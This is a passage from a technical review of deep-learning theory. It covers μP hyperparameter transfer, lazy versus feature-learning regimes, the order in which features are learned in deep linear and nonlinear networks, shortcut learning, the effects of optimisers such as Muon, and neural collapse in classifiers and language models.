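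Developers mainly use μP to save money. Under the standard scheme, the best learning rate depends on width. In one image-recognition network in *Tensor Programs V*, it shifted by roughly a factor of ten as the layers grew from 256 to 8,192 units. Under μP, the best learning rate for 128 units was also the best for 8,192. A developer can therefore try many settings on a small model and use the best ones on a large model. *Tensor Programs V* copied settings from a model with 40 million parameters to one with 6.7 billion, which then outperformed the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. The search cost 7% as much as training the large model once.

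The likely reason is that under μP, networks of different widths all approximate the same infinitely wide network. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) records the conjecture that feature learning in this infinite-width limit is the main cause. But Simon and colleagues point out that the infinite-width theory doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at the widths people use. Settings for weight decay and dropout also don't transfer, and according to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), recent research finds that the method helps mainly early in training unless developers also adjust the weight decay.

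### The teacher and the student

Chizat and colleagues illustrated the two kinds of training with a small experiment, which Simon and colleagues reproduced in a slightly different form. A "teacher" network with three hidden ReLUs generates the desired outputs, and a "student" network with 200 hidden ReLUs learns to match them. The inputs have two dimensions, so each hidden unit's incoming weights can be drawn as an arrow. The student's output is the sum of its hidden units' contributions, divided by 200 and multiplied by α.

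With α = 0.1, the student's arrows grew considerably and turned until they clustered around the teacher's three directions. The loss also fell with α = 30, but the arrows hardly moved. For comparison, dividing by the square root of the width would correspond to α = √200, or about 14. The student had the same size and task in both runs, so the multiplier alone determined whether its hidden layer came to reflect the teacher's structure.

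The original experiment used 20 student units and 15 training points, and varied the size of the starting weights instead of a multiplier. For ReLU networks without biases, this has much the same effect, since doubling all the weights in both layers multiplies the output by four. The training loss came close to zero whether the starting weights were small or large. In a larger version, with 100 input dimensions, 50 units and 1,000 training points, the error on new inputs grew with the size of the starting weights until it levelled off at the error of the linearised network.

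Chizat and colleagues also made standard image-recognition networks lazy by raising the multiplier to 10 million. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a widened version of the network VGG-11 reached a test accuracy of 89.7% with ordinary training and 61.7% with lazy training. For a widened ResNet, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%. Some older methods that don't learn features had scored over 80%.

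Lack of feature learning is only part of the reason for these gaps. The lazy VGG-11 classified just 61.0% of its training images correctly, although it had enough weights to fit them all. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to gradient descent making very slow progress along some directions of the linearised problem. They cite another linearised network that reached 77.4% accuracy with an architecture designed to avoid this slow progress.

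### How many examples feature learning saves

Feature learning should help most when the target depends on only a few directions of the input, as in the teacher–student experiment. A counting argument shows why fixed features struggle with such targets. Suppose each input consists of d numbers, each +1 or −1 at random, and the target is the product of some p of them. There are "d choose p" possible targets, and no two are correlated.

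A kernel method trained on n examples always outputs a weighted sum of n functions, one for each training input, and these functions don't depend on the target. Combinations of n functions can account for at most n uncorrelated targets in full. If always answering 0 counts as an error of 1, the average squared error over all the targets is therefore at least

1 − n / (d choose p)

With d = 100 and p = 4 there are 3,921,225 possible targets, so a kernel method needs almost two million examples to reduce the average error to one half. It needs that many because it has to use the same features for every possible target.

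A network that learns features can concentrate on the directions that matter. Simon and colleagues list several proofs that this saves examples, among them one by Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (2022). The inputs there are d independent Gaussian numbers, and the target is a polynomial of degree p that depends on only r directions. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the numbers of examples are:

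- dᵖ for kernel methods
- d²r + drᵖ for a network with one hidden layer

For d = 100, r = 2 and p = 4, the first is 100 million and the second is 21,600. The degree p is now an exponent on r, the number of relevant directions, instead of on d, the total number of directions.

The theorem assumes that the network takes one large gradient step on its hidden layer and then trains only its output layer, which is simpler than ordinary training. It also requires each relevant direction to show up in the target's average curvature, because that is what the first step detects. A product of four different inputs has zero average curvature, so the theorem doesn't cover the Gaussian version of the targets in the counting argument. Feature learning helps when the gradient contains some information about the relevant directions early in training.

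### Is fine-tuning lazy?

Developers adapt a trained language model to a new task by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning starts from the weights that earlier training produced, so a lazy network would keep the features it had already learned. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether RoBERTa-base, a model trained to fill in missing words, behaves this way. They used 14 classification tasks, with 16 or 64 examples per label, and phrased each task as a blank to fill. For a film review, the model might have to complete "It was" with "great" or "terrible".

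Regression with the pretrained model's tangent kernel did about as well as fine-tuning on 12 of the tasks. On 8 of these, fine-tuning consistently met two criteria for lazy training: the linearised model recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the relative change in the kernel averaged less than 2.

The thresholds, which Malladi and colleagues chose by hand, are lenient. The two-weight model with α = 1 would pass both, since its linearised version recovers 83% of the improvement and its kernel doubles, a relative change of 1. Yet its hidden activation grows by 41%. Simon and colleagues cite the Malladi study as evidence that fine-tuning is nearly linear, but its results would also be compatible with a fair amount of change in the hidden layers.

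Malladi and colleagues proved that fine-tuning a very wide model becomes lazy if the model can already nearly solve the task as a fill-in-the-blank problem, because its starting output is then close to the target, which makes κ small. The kernel did badly on tasks with unnatural prompts. It reached 56.0% on sorting questions by type, where the prompt was just a colon, compared with 80.3% for fine-tuning, both with 16 examples per label.

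Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) agree in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* that fine-tuning isn't always close to linear. To keep it close, they add a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights. They used LoRA, which trains only small additions to the weight matrices. On a film-review task, a strong penalty reduced the distance between the model's outputs and those of its linearised version from 2.79 to 2.30, while accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 91.2%. But weaker penalties increased the distance between outputs to as much as 3.40.

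For larger models, *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports straight-line approximation errors between 0.0007 and 0.018 on two tasks, with the smallest errors in models of 13 and 34 billion parameters. But any smooth network is almost linear when its weights move a short enough distance, so these errors are weak evidence about fine-tuning that moves the weights further.

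In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) offer indirect evidence from eleven language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They took relations the models knew, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia became "zebra". They fine-tuned all of each model's weights on some places, without stating the rule, and tested the model on others. A model that had learned to answer "crab" for Paris should give the same answer for Munich.

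The models learned all the training examples, but how well they generalised varied by relation. The best predictor of generalisation was how accurately a linear probe could read the original relation from the model before fine-tuning. Across 70 relations, the two were correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 in every model, and at 0.70 to 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled for factors including how well the model could recall the original answers.

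We would expect this if fine-tuning mostly attaches new answers to existing features. But Mehri and Schütze did not measure how far the hidden layers moved, and rich training might also build more easily on information that is already easy to read. The case for nearly lazy fine-tuning is therefore strongest for short training on tasks that resemble what the model already does.

### Between and beyond the two regimes

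The multiplier α can take any value, so lazy and rich training are the ends of a continuum. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that the relative sizes of the starting weights in different layers matter as well as their overall size. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025) argues that there are several kinds of rich training, which cannot be told apart by measuring how far the weights moved.

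They look at the cloud of activations that a layer produces for each category, such as all pictures of cats. Their main measure, manifold capacity, is high if a flat boundary can still separate the clouds after a random projection to few dimensions. Roughly,

capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D

where R is the radius of a cloud relative to the distance of its centre from the origin, and D is the number of dimensions in which it effectively spreads. Clouds with R = 1 and D = 10 have a capacity of 0.2. A network can raise this to 0.5 by halving the radius, or by leaving the radius alone and reducing the dimension to 4.

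Chou and colleagues found that networks use both methods. As they moved small networks from lazy towards rich training, the radius and the dimension both shrank. When training became richer still, the dimension kept shrinking but the radius grew again. Capacity rose as training became richer, both in these networks and in image-recognition networks trained on CIFAR-10.

The initial weights also affect how much training changes the hidden layers. Chou and colleagues trained recurrent networks on simple decision tasks from neuroscience and varied the rank of the initial weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions it acts on. All the networks finished with about the same capacity, but those with low-rank initial weights started with less. They therefore changed more and would count as richer, although their final layers separated the categories no better. Their clouds ended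 up with a larger radius and a smaller dimension than those of the other networks.

More feature learning can also make a layer less useful for other tasks. Chou and colleagues trained networks on the ten categories of CIFAR-10, then trained a linear probe on the last layer to recognise the hundred categories of CIFAR-100. The probe's accuracy improved as training became rich but dropped sharply at the richest settings, where accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still rising. In VGG-11, the clouds for the new categories had grown in radius, and in ResNet-18 they had spread over more dimensions.

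## Which features are learned, and in what order

Rich training changes what the hidden layers encode, and some features appear early, others much later and some never. Theorists can derive the order exactly for a deep linear network, which has no activation functions. Such a network learns in stages because each layer's weights multiply those of the next, even though the extra layers don't add to what it can compute.

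### Two layers without an activation function

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, split the training data into patterns. Each pattern pairs a combination of inputs with the associated combination of outputs. The pattern's singular value, s, measures how strong that association is in the data.

For one pattern, let a be the strength of the connection from its inputs to the hidden layer, and b the strength of the connection from the hidden layer to its outputs. The network's response to the pattern is u = ab, and it should be s. With very small steps, gradient descent changes the two strengths at the rates

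da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The factor s − u is the remaining error. The factor u is there because the gradient for each layer contains the other layer's weight, so a pattern that is still weak in both layers grows slowly. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

u(t) = s e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u₀)

where u₀ is the starting value. The pattern reaches half its final strength at t = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / 2s. Starting from 0.01, a pattern with s = 4 gets there at t = 0.75 and one with s = 1 at t = 2.30.

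In a network with one layer of weights, a pattern's strength b follows the equation db/dt = s − b, where s is the pattern's singular value. Starting from zero, every pattern reaches half its final strength at t = ln 2, or about 0.69, whatever its singular value. The table shows each pattern's strength as a share of its final value.

| Time | Two layers, s = 4 | Two layers, s = 1 | One layer, either pattern |
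|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 50% | 4% | 53% |
| 1.5 | nearly 100% | 17% | 78% |
| 2.3 | 100% | 50% | 90% |

The staging therefore comes from depth. It also depends on small starting weights. If u₀ is 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the two patterns reach half strength at 1.32 and 4.61, and the gap between them grows from 1.55 to 3.28. For L layers, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, give the equation as

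du/dt = L u^(2 − 2/L) (s − u)

At u = 0.01, a third layer cuts the growth rate to about a third of its value with two layers.

Between stages the loss hardly falls because the network is near a saddle point, where the loss is flat but would fall if the weights moved far enough in certain directions. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) proves for a simpler kind of linear network that, as the starting weights shrink to zero, training becomes a series of jumps from one saddle to the next. At each saddle, the network fits the data as well as it can using only some of the coefficients.

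The exact solution assumes that the inputs are whitened, meaning uncorrelated and of equal variance, and that the two layers are balanced (a = b). It also assumes that the starting weights are aligned with the patterns, so that the patterns do not interfere with one another. Saxe and colleagues found in simulations that the formula was still a good approximation for linear networks with small random starting weights, which are not aligned. It also roughly matched networks with a curved activation function (tanh) on the same task, though they warned that this probably depends on the problem.

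The order can also determine which patterns the network learns at all. If the hidden layer has only N units and the data contain more than N patterns, the only stable outcome is that the network learns the N strongest.

### Animals before birds

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) applied the same mathematics to learning about living things. In a version of its example, a network has to list the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move and the plants have roots. Each also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

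The strongest pattern, with s = 2.65, is what the bird, fish, tree and flower have in common. The difference between animals and plants is second, with s = 1.73. The differences between bird and fish and between tree and flower each have s = 1. If all the patterns start at a strength of 0.01, they reach half strength at times of about 1.05, 1.49 and 2.30 respectively, so the network learns the broad distinction before the fine ones.

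During training, the network makes errors that nothing in the data supports. With only the first pattern, its best estimate for "flies" is 0.25 for every item, because one item in four flies. The second pattern changes this to 0.5 for animals and 0 for plants. The third raises the canary's value to 1 and lowers the salmon's to 0. The network therefore wrongly raises the salmon's value before lowering it, though the value peaks at only about 0.3 because the stages overlap. Saxe and colleagues proved that a one-layer network never makes this kind of error, and likened such errors to some children's belief that worms have bones.

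They also showed that this order holds generally for data of this kind. They generated properties that mutated at random along the branches of an evolutionary tree, and found that broader distinctions always had larger singular values. An earlier nonlinear network, trained on a similar set of plants and animals, had separated them in the same order.

Some categories are too faint to learn. For a category hidden in random data, Saxe and colleagues define the coherence

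C = SNR × (items in the category × features in the category) / √(all items × all features)

where the signal-to-noise ratio SNR is larger the more often the features occur inside the category than outside it. A network learns nothing of the category if C is 1 or less. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 features has C = 1.26 and is learnable. One of 30 items and 30 features has C = 0.71 and is not.

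### Simple functions first

Nonlinear networks often learn in stages too, and usually learn simpler functions before more complex ones. Researchers call this simplicity bias, but they measure simplicity in different ways. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more study of training, reviews several. Refinetti and colleagues found in 2023 that networks first use differences between the average inputs of each class, then correlations between pairs of inputs, and later more complicated statistics. Language models first match the overall frequencies of words. In other studies, networks learned slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones.

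Any image is a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks lie). *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) reports that image classifiers learned to use the amplitudes before the phases.

*Position* also raises an alternative explanation, that networks may learn whatever is most frequent in the data, and natural data may happen to be full of patterns that simple statistics can describe. The deep linear network fits this explanation quite well, since the singular value measures how much of the data a pattern accounts for. The network learns a broad distinction first because it affects more items and properties.

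For nonlinear networks with two layers of weights, *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes the stages as a cycle. Most neurons begin dormant, with very small weights. During a plateau, each dormant neuron turns towards the direction that would most reduce the remaining error. When one becomes active, the active neurons readjust together and the loss drops. The theory predicts the order, timing and size of the drops. Simon and colleagues list other conditions that strengthen the tendency to learn a few components first, including more layers, noisier gradients from small batches, and weight decay.

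### Easy and hard directions

Theorists also study how much data a nonlinear network needs to find a feature. They often use multi-index models, in which the input is a random d-dimensional vector and the target y depends only on the input's components along a few directions.

Some input directions are easy to learn because the target correlates with them, either from the start or once the network has learned other directions. For example, if the target is y = z₁ + z₁z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the input's coordinates along two directions, only z₁ correlates with y at first. Once the network has learned z₁, it can use the z₁z₂ term to learn z₂.

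If y = z², however, an input and its mirror image give the same answer. Examples that would pull a neuron towards the direction are balanced by others that would push it away, so the average gradient along it is zero. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, call such directions hard. More precisely, a direction is hard if the average position along it is still zero when we know the answer and the position along every other relevant direction. A task can have both easy and hard directions. In y = z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂, the sum z₁ + z₂ is easy, but the difference z₁ − z₂ is hard, because swapping z₁ and z₂ reverses the sign of the difference without changing y or the sum.

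Gradient descent learns the easy directions in a number of steps that doesn't grow with the dimension d, and then arrives near a saddle. To go further, it has to follow a direction in which the loss curves downwards. Montanari and Wang studied the Hessian, the matrix that describes this curvature, as d and the number of examples n grow together with a fixed ratio δ = n/d. When δ is below a threshold, δ_NN, random variation in the data hides the hard directions. Above the threshold, one downward-curving direction separates from the rest and points partly along a hard direction.

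For y = z² and a network with a single neuron, the calculated threshold is δ_NN ≈ 6.0, while the best known algorithm needs only δ = 0.5. With d = 1,000, the network needs about 6,000 examples and the algorithm needs 500. In simulations with up to 4,000 dimensions, the neuron began to succeed near the predicted threshold. When it started from weights computed by the best spectral method, it needed about one-fifth as much data as when it started from random weights.

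Montanari and Wang proved the change in the Hessian, and their simulations support the hypothesis that gradient descent then follows the new direction. The threshold also depends on the loss function, the activation function, the learning rate and the starting weights, so the task alone doesn't determine whether a network will learn a feature from a given amount of data. Above the threshold, the network may learn the hard direction long after it has fitted its training data, which is one way the delayed generalisation called grokking can happen.

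### Neural Low-Degree Filtering

Montanari and Wang's network has one hidden layer. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, extended the idea to many layers with a procedure that imitates early training but is much easier to analyse. It builds the network from the bottom up. Write z for the activations of the layer below (the raw input, for the first layer) and y for the label, shifted so that its average is zero. Then, for each layer:

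1. Compute the average of yz, which gives the direction most correlated with the label.
2. Compute the matrix C, the average of y z zᵀ, and find its eigenvectors.
3. Keep the direction from step 1 and the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, ignoring sign. Discard everything else.
4. Pass the results through a layer of random weights and an activation function, and use its output as the next layer's z.

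After the last layer, the procedure fits a single weighted sum to the labels. No step uses backpropagation. For a unit vector v, vᵀCv is the average of y(v·z)², so step 2 finds directions whose squared activation correlates with the label.

XOR shows how this helps. Suppose the inputs are +1 or −1 and y = x₁x₂, which is +1 when they agree. Neither input correlates with y, so step 1 produces no useful feature. But C has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, so its eigenvectors correspond to the sum x₁ + x₂ and the difference x₁ − x₂. The square of the sum is 4 when the inputs agree and 0 when they differ, so a layer that applies a nonlinear function to the sum can solve the task.

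The procedure resembles training because, when weights are small, the slope of a neuron's activation function is roughly c₀ + c₁(w·z), where w is the list of its incoming weights. Each gradient step therefore adds a multiple of the direction from step 1 and a multiple of Cw. Multiplying by C repeatedly makes w grow fastest along the eigenvectors of C with the largest eigenvalues, much as strong patterns outgrow weak ones in the deep linear network. The derivation covers only early training, and it requires training the layers one at a time, with starting weights in each layer much smaller than in the one below.

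The theory predicts that a feature appears when its correlation with the label exceeds the noise in C, which is roughly proportional to √(D/n). Here n is the number of examples and D is the number of directions still competing with the feature. Four times as much data halves the noise, so the network can learn weaker features.

It also explains when depth helps. Dandi and colleagues constructed a target in which d inputs determine √d hidden variables, each a quadratic function of the inputs, and a quadratic function of those variables determines the answer. A method with fixed features must learn the whole composition at once and needs at least about d⁴ examples to beat guessing. Filtering finds the hidden variables first and needs about d^2.5. For d = 100, ignoring constants, that is 100 million examples against 100,000. In simulations with d between 80 and 140, the error fell at about the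 predicted point.

This advantage disappears if the intermediate steps have no effect on C. For the parity of three inputs, for example, the procedure selects only noise, no matter how many layers it has.

Dandi and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10 photographs, with the task of separating animals from vehicles:

- With little data, or early in training, filtering did as well as gradient descent or better. Gradient descent overtook it with more data and more steps.
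- Individual directions became stable at close to the predicted number of examples.
- In a convolutional network, filtering the raw pixels gave a colour detector followed by edge detectors, similar to those that ordinary training produces.
- When they trained a network with four hidden layers one layer at a time, each layer moved towards the directions that filtering had selected for it. When they trained all the layers together, these clean steps disappeared.

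The last result matters most for ordinary networks, whose layers train together. The filtering theory seems to describe which features are available early in training, and covers less of how later training revises them. In the CIFAR-10 data, Dandi and colleagues found that the label correlated steadily less with more complicated combinations of activations, which supports stopping at squares.

Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, examined an even earlier stage, the first gradient step. They described each layer by how similar its activations are for every pair of training inputs. In a very wide linear network, one step adds a single component, aligned with the targets, to these similarities. Deeper layers change much more, because the component's size in layer ℓ is proportional to ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6, which is 1 for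 the first layer, 5 for the second, 14 for the third and 30 for the fourth.

The new component doesn't always improve predictions. Bhandarkar and Hanin fitted a regression to the changed features, with a penalty that shrinks its predictions towards zero. The step multiplied every prediction by the same factor of at least 1, which undid some of the shrinkage but also amplified noise. The step helped when the inputs varied strongly along one direction and the target depended on that direction. If the inputs varied equally in all directions, no setting did better than a well-tuned regression on the original features.

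### When an easy cue crowds out a better one

In the deep linear network, each pattern accounts for a separate part of the output, so learning a strong pattern delays learning the weak ones but doesn't prevent it. But real data often contain several cues to the same answer, and a network that learns the easy one may never learn the others. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on 50,000 images. Each image paired either a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car or a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck, so either half was enough to classify it. The researchers then shuffled either the digits or the photographs among the test images. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect, the networks scored about 0.5 with the digits shuffled and 1.0 with the photographs shuffled,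 which shows that they used only the digits.

The error signal in backpropagation may explain this. If a network can give the right class a probability of 0.99 from the digit alone, the error signal at the output is only −0.01, which leaves little to train units that would detect cars and trucks.

Networks can rely on an easy cue even when it is less accurate than the alternatives. In another of Shah and colleagues' datasets, a single straight boundary on one input could correctly classify at most 95% of the examples. Each of the other inputs allowed perfect accuracy but needed a boundary with several pieces. The networks still relied only on the input with the straight boundary. Neither combining the answers of several networks nor training on deliberately altered inputs solved the problem. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, on the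 images of digits and vehicles, a method based on the strongest spectral components produces networks that use the photographs.

More data can make a network stop relying on a shortcut. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) compares learning with compressing the labels into as few bits as possible, counting the bits for both the rule and its mistakes. Suppose a simple rule takes 10 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits of error per example, while a complex one takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.1. The simple rule takes fewer bits in total until there are more than 2,475 examples. In the paper's experiments, networks switched features in the order this account predicts. More data can also make a network less reliable, by leading it to learn a complex but unreliable feature that it would not have learned from less data.

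### An optimiser that finishes weak patterns first

The order also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Muon, an optimiser used for DeepSeek-V4 and other models, gives every pattern in an update the same size. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) analysed a simplified version of Muon on deep linear networks and found that it learns all patterns at the same time but finishes learning the weaker ones first.

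The earlier example shows the reversal. Suppose a and b both start at 0.1 and grow at a constant speed of 1, whatever the size of the gradient. A pattern is complete when ab = s, so each weight must reach √s. The pattern with s = 1 therefore finishes first, after 0.9 units of time, and the one with s = 4 finishes after 1.9.

Whether this helps depends on the data. Dragutinović and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with one added pixel, whose position also identified the digit. When the pixel was dim, ordinary gradient descent relied on the digit's shape for longer than Muon did, and reached higher accuracy on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was bright enough, it became the dominant cue and Muon did better. Gradient descent therefore favoured the pixel, a simple cue by most definitions, only when it was also strong.

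Learning everything at once can also prevent a network from finding what different tasks have in common. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues gave a linear network seven input formats and seven output formats for the same four numbers, connected by a shared hidden layer. They trained it on 14 of the 49 format combinations. With gradient descent, the network also produced the right outputs for the other 35, and its shared layer used about four dimensions, one for each number. With simplified Muon, it fitted the training combinations perfectly but failed on the others, and its shared layer used many more dimensions.

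Jacobs and Burkholz found that small batches restore much of the usual order. Simplified Muon responds only to the sign of a pattern's remaining error, so errors of 0.1 and 0.2 have the same effect. When random noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added, the sign is often wrong, but it averages about 0.08 for the smaller error and 0.16 for the larger, so stronger patterns grow faster again. In their experiments on image and language models, smaller batches also led to representations with fewer effective dimensions. The ordering in two-layer simulations was more pronounced than the formula predicts. Jacobs and Burkholz suggest this may be because real batch noise is concentrated in a few directions, while the formula spreads it evenly over all of them.

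## The geometry that trained layers settle into

Training can reach a low loss in many ways, but trained layers often end up arranged in similar patterns. The clearest pattern appears in the last hidden layer of image classifiers. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training networks after they had stopped making mistakes on their training images. The loss still falls in this phase, because the network grows more confident. Across seven datasets and three architectures, they found four tendencies, which they named neural collapse:

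- The activations for all training images of a class converge to one point, the class mean.
- Measured from the average of all the class means, these means become equally long, with the same angle between every pair.
- The output weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest.

### Three classes at 120 degrees

The number of classes determines the angle. Let m₁ to m_C be the class means after subtracting their average, so that they add up to zero. If they all have length r and every pair is separated by the angle θ, then

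0 = |m₁ + … + m_C|² = Cr² + C(C − 1)r² cos θ

which gives cos θ = −1/(C − 1). With three classes the cosine is −1/2, and the means sit 120 degrees apart at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Four classes form a regular tetrahedron. With ten the angle is about 96 degrees, and with a thousand the means are almost perpendicular.

Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, points out that any C centred vectors of equal length have an average pairwise cosine of −1/(C − 1), so this average is a result of arithmetic rather than learning. For example, if four class means lie at the corners of a square, each has cosines of −1, 0 and 0 with the other three, which average −1/3, just as in a tetrahedron. An average near the predicted value is therefore not evidence of collapse, which requires the individual angles to be equal. Papyan and colleagues found that the angles did become equal.

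### Why training produces the collapse

*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) explained the pattern with a simplified model. The model ignores the earlier layers and optimizes the last layer's activations directly, with one freely adjustable vector per image. The loss is cross-entropy, −log p for the right class, plus a penalty on the squared size of the activations and output weights, which stands in for weight decay.

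In this model, the position of every image in a class solves the same problem of getting a high score for that class at the lowest penalty. For given output weights, the problem has only one solution, so all the images of the class end up at the same point. Lining up the output weights with the class means gives high scores without long vectors. The equal angles come from the shape of the loss. If three class means have length 1 and each class's output weight vector has length 4 and points the same way as its mean, the average loss is 0.005 when the means are 120 degrees apart. The loss rises to 0.014 when two of the means are 90 degrees apart and the third is 135 degrees from both, because moving two classes closer together raises the loss more than moving the third farther away lowers it.

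Zhu and colleagues proved that if the classes are equally common and the layer has at least as many dimensions as there are classes, every global minimum is fully collapsed. If the layer has more dimensions than classes, there are no other local minima. They also fixed the output weights of real networks in the predicted arrangement from the start, which reduced memory use by over 20% for one network without making it less accurate.

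In a real network, activations can't be chosen freely, because the earlier layers have to compute them. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, proved that with weight decay and normalised activations, the best solutions for complete residual networks and transformers come closer to collapse as the networks get deeper. The proof assumes that identical inputs always have the same label, and it doesn't show that training finds these solutions.

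### Where the collapse fails

Collapse is not the best solution for some deep networks. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied one such network, with several linear layers on top of freely chosen activations, trained without weight decay. When many matrices of fixed size are multiplied together, the product is larger if each matrix concentrates on a few directions. Collapse needs C − 1 directions for C classes. A solution that uses only r directions, all equally, gets scores that are larger by a factor of ((C − 1)/r)^(L/2), where L is the number of linear layers. For ten classes, two directions and four layers, that factor is about 20, and the class means form a regular ten-sided polygon, with neighbours 36 degrees apart. The network separates the classes less well but is more confident, which lowers the training loss. Collapse is still a local optimum,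 and Garrod and colleagues showed that random starting weights push very wide networks towards it, which may explain why it is so common in practice.

The choice of optimiser also affects whether a network reaches neural collapse. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, trained about 3,900 networks and found that those trained with Adam often collapsed in this way, while those trained with its variant AdamW didn't. Adam adds weight decay to the gradient before rescaling the gradient, whereas AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step.

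Zhao and colleagues explained the difference using one requirement of collapse, that the output weights sum to zero across the classes. Cross-entropy's error signals always sum to zero across the classes (for example, 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3), so ordinary gradient descent leaves the sum of the weights unchanged while weight decay steadily shrinks it toward zero. Adam and AdamW behave more like methods that use only the sign of each gradient. The signs in the example add up to 1, so such updates can change the sum of the weights. In one image network, the measure of this sum ended at 0.34 with Adam, 81% below its starting value, but rose to 5.33 with AdamW. Variation within classes still fell by 97% with AdamW, so part of the collapse pattern still appeared. Weight decay also matters when the output is a continuous quantity rather than a class. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) reports that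 networks without enough weight decay reached low error without the corresponding geometry.

Language models are the most important exception. Their classes are the possible next tokens, which far outnumber the hidden dimensions, and the same text can continue in several ways. Abrahao measured the hidden states of 14 models near the output. In 13 of them, 79–91% of the variance was among contexts with the same next token, and in the other it was 69%. Differences between broad categories of tokens accounted for only 4–12%, again with one exception. The same-token share was not consistently smaller in larger models, which suggests that the spread is not just unfinished collapse.

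Abrahao argues that the spread stores information about the context. Two passages may both continue with "bank" but make different alternatives likely, so the model can't represent them identically. For categories of two tokens, Abrahao proves that the spread must be at least proportional to how much information the context provides about which of them comes next. In the Pythia models, the categories' share of the variance peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand training steps, fell to 5–7% by mid-training, and then partly recovered in four of the six model sizes.

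### What the collapse leaves open

Neural collapse determines the distances between class means but not their orientation. Rotating all the means and output weights together leaves the pattern unchanged, so the pattern doesn't determine what any single neuron responds to. All classes also end up equally far apart, with a cat as far from a dog as from a truck, and the geometry doesn't show which properties of the image the earlier layers used to tell them apart.

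When Zhu and colleagues trained networks on random labels, the last layer collapsed in the same way, even though the networks could only memorize which image had which label. This suggests that the pattern depends little on the content of the images. Collapse on the training images also does not carry over fully to new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that test images did not collapse in a standard network, and that in several settings more collapse on the training data went with worse performance on test data or on new tasks.

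### Two labels instead of four classes

The form of the labels can change the geometry. Suppose a network sorts handwritten digits into small even, small odd, large even and large odd. If these are four separate classes, collapse puts the class means at the corners of a tetrahedron. The same task can instead use two yes-or-no labels, one for parity and one for size. Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025) proved in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks* that under certain conditions the four means then form a rectangle, with parity along one side and size along the other.

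Neuroscientists call such a representation abstract, because each variable has its own direction regardless of the values of the others. The parallelism score measures this by taking the cosine between the step from even to odd among small digits and the same step among large digits, averaged over all such comparisons. The score is 1 for a rectangle, where the two steps are parallel, and 0 for a tetrahedron, where they are perpendicular. A weighted sum can recover both labels from either shape, so a network can be accurate on the task without having an abstract representation. But a parity detector trained on small digits is guaranteed to work on large ones only if the shape is a rectangle.

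The theorem covers every global minimum of the loss, provided that:

- the network has one hidden layer of ReLUs, with at least two neurons per label;
- training minimises squared error plus a small amount of weight decay on both layers;
- the desired outputs are exactly the yes-or-no variables, and all their combinations are equally common;
- the inputs are uncorrelated with one another, or vary at least as much along the directions that match the labels as along any others.

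Under these conditions, the proof also shows that each active neuron responds to one value of one label, such as "odd", and ignores the other label. With an activation function that is symmetric around zero, such as tanh, the layer has the same geometry, but single neurons generally mix the labels. So even when the task fixes a layer's geometry, whether its neurons can be interpreted individually depends on the activation function.

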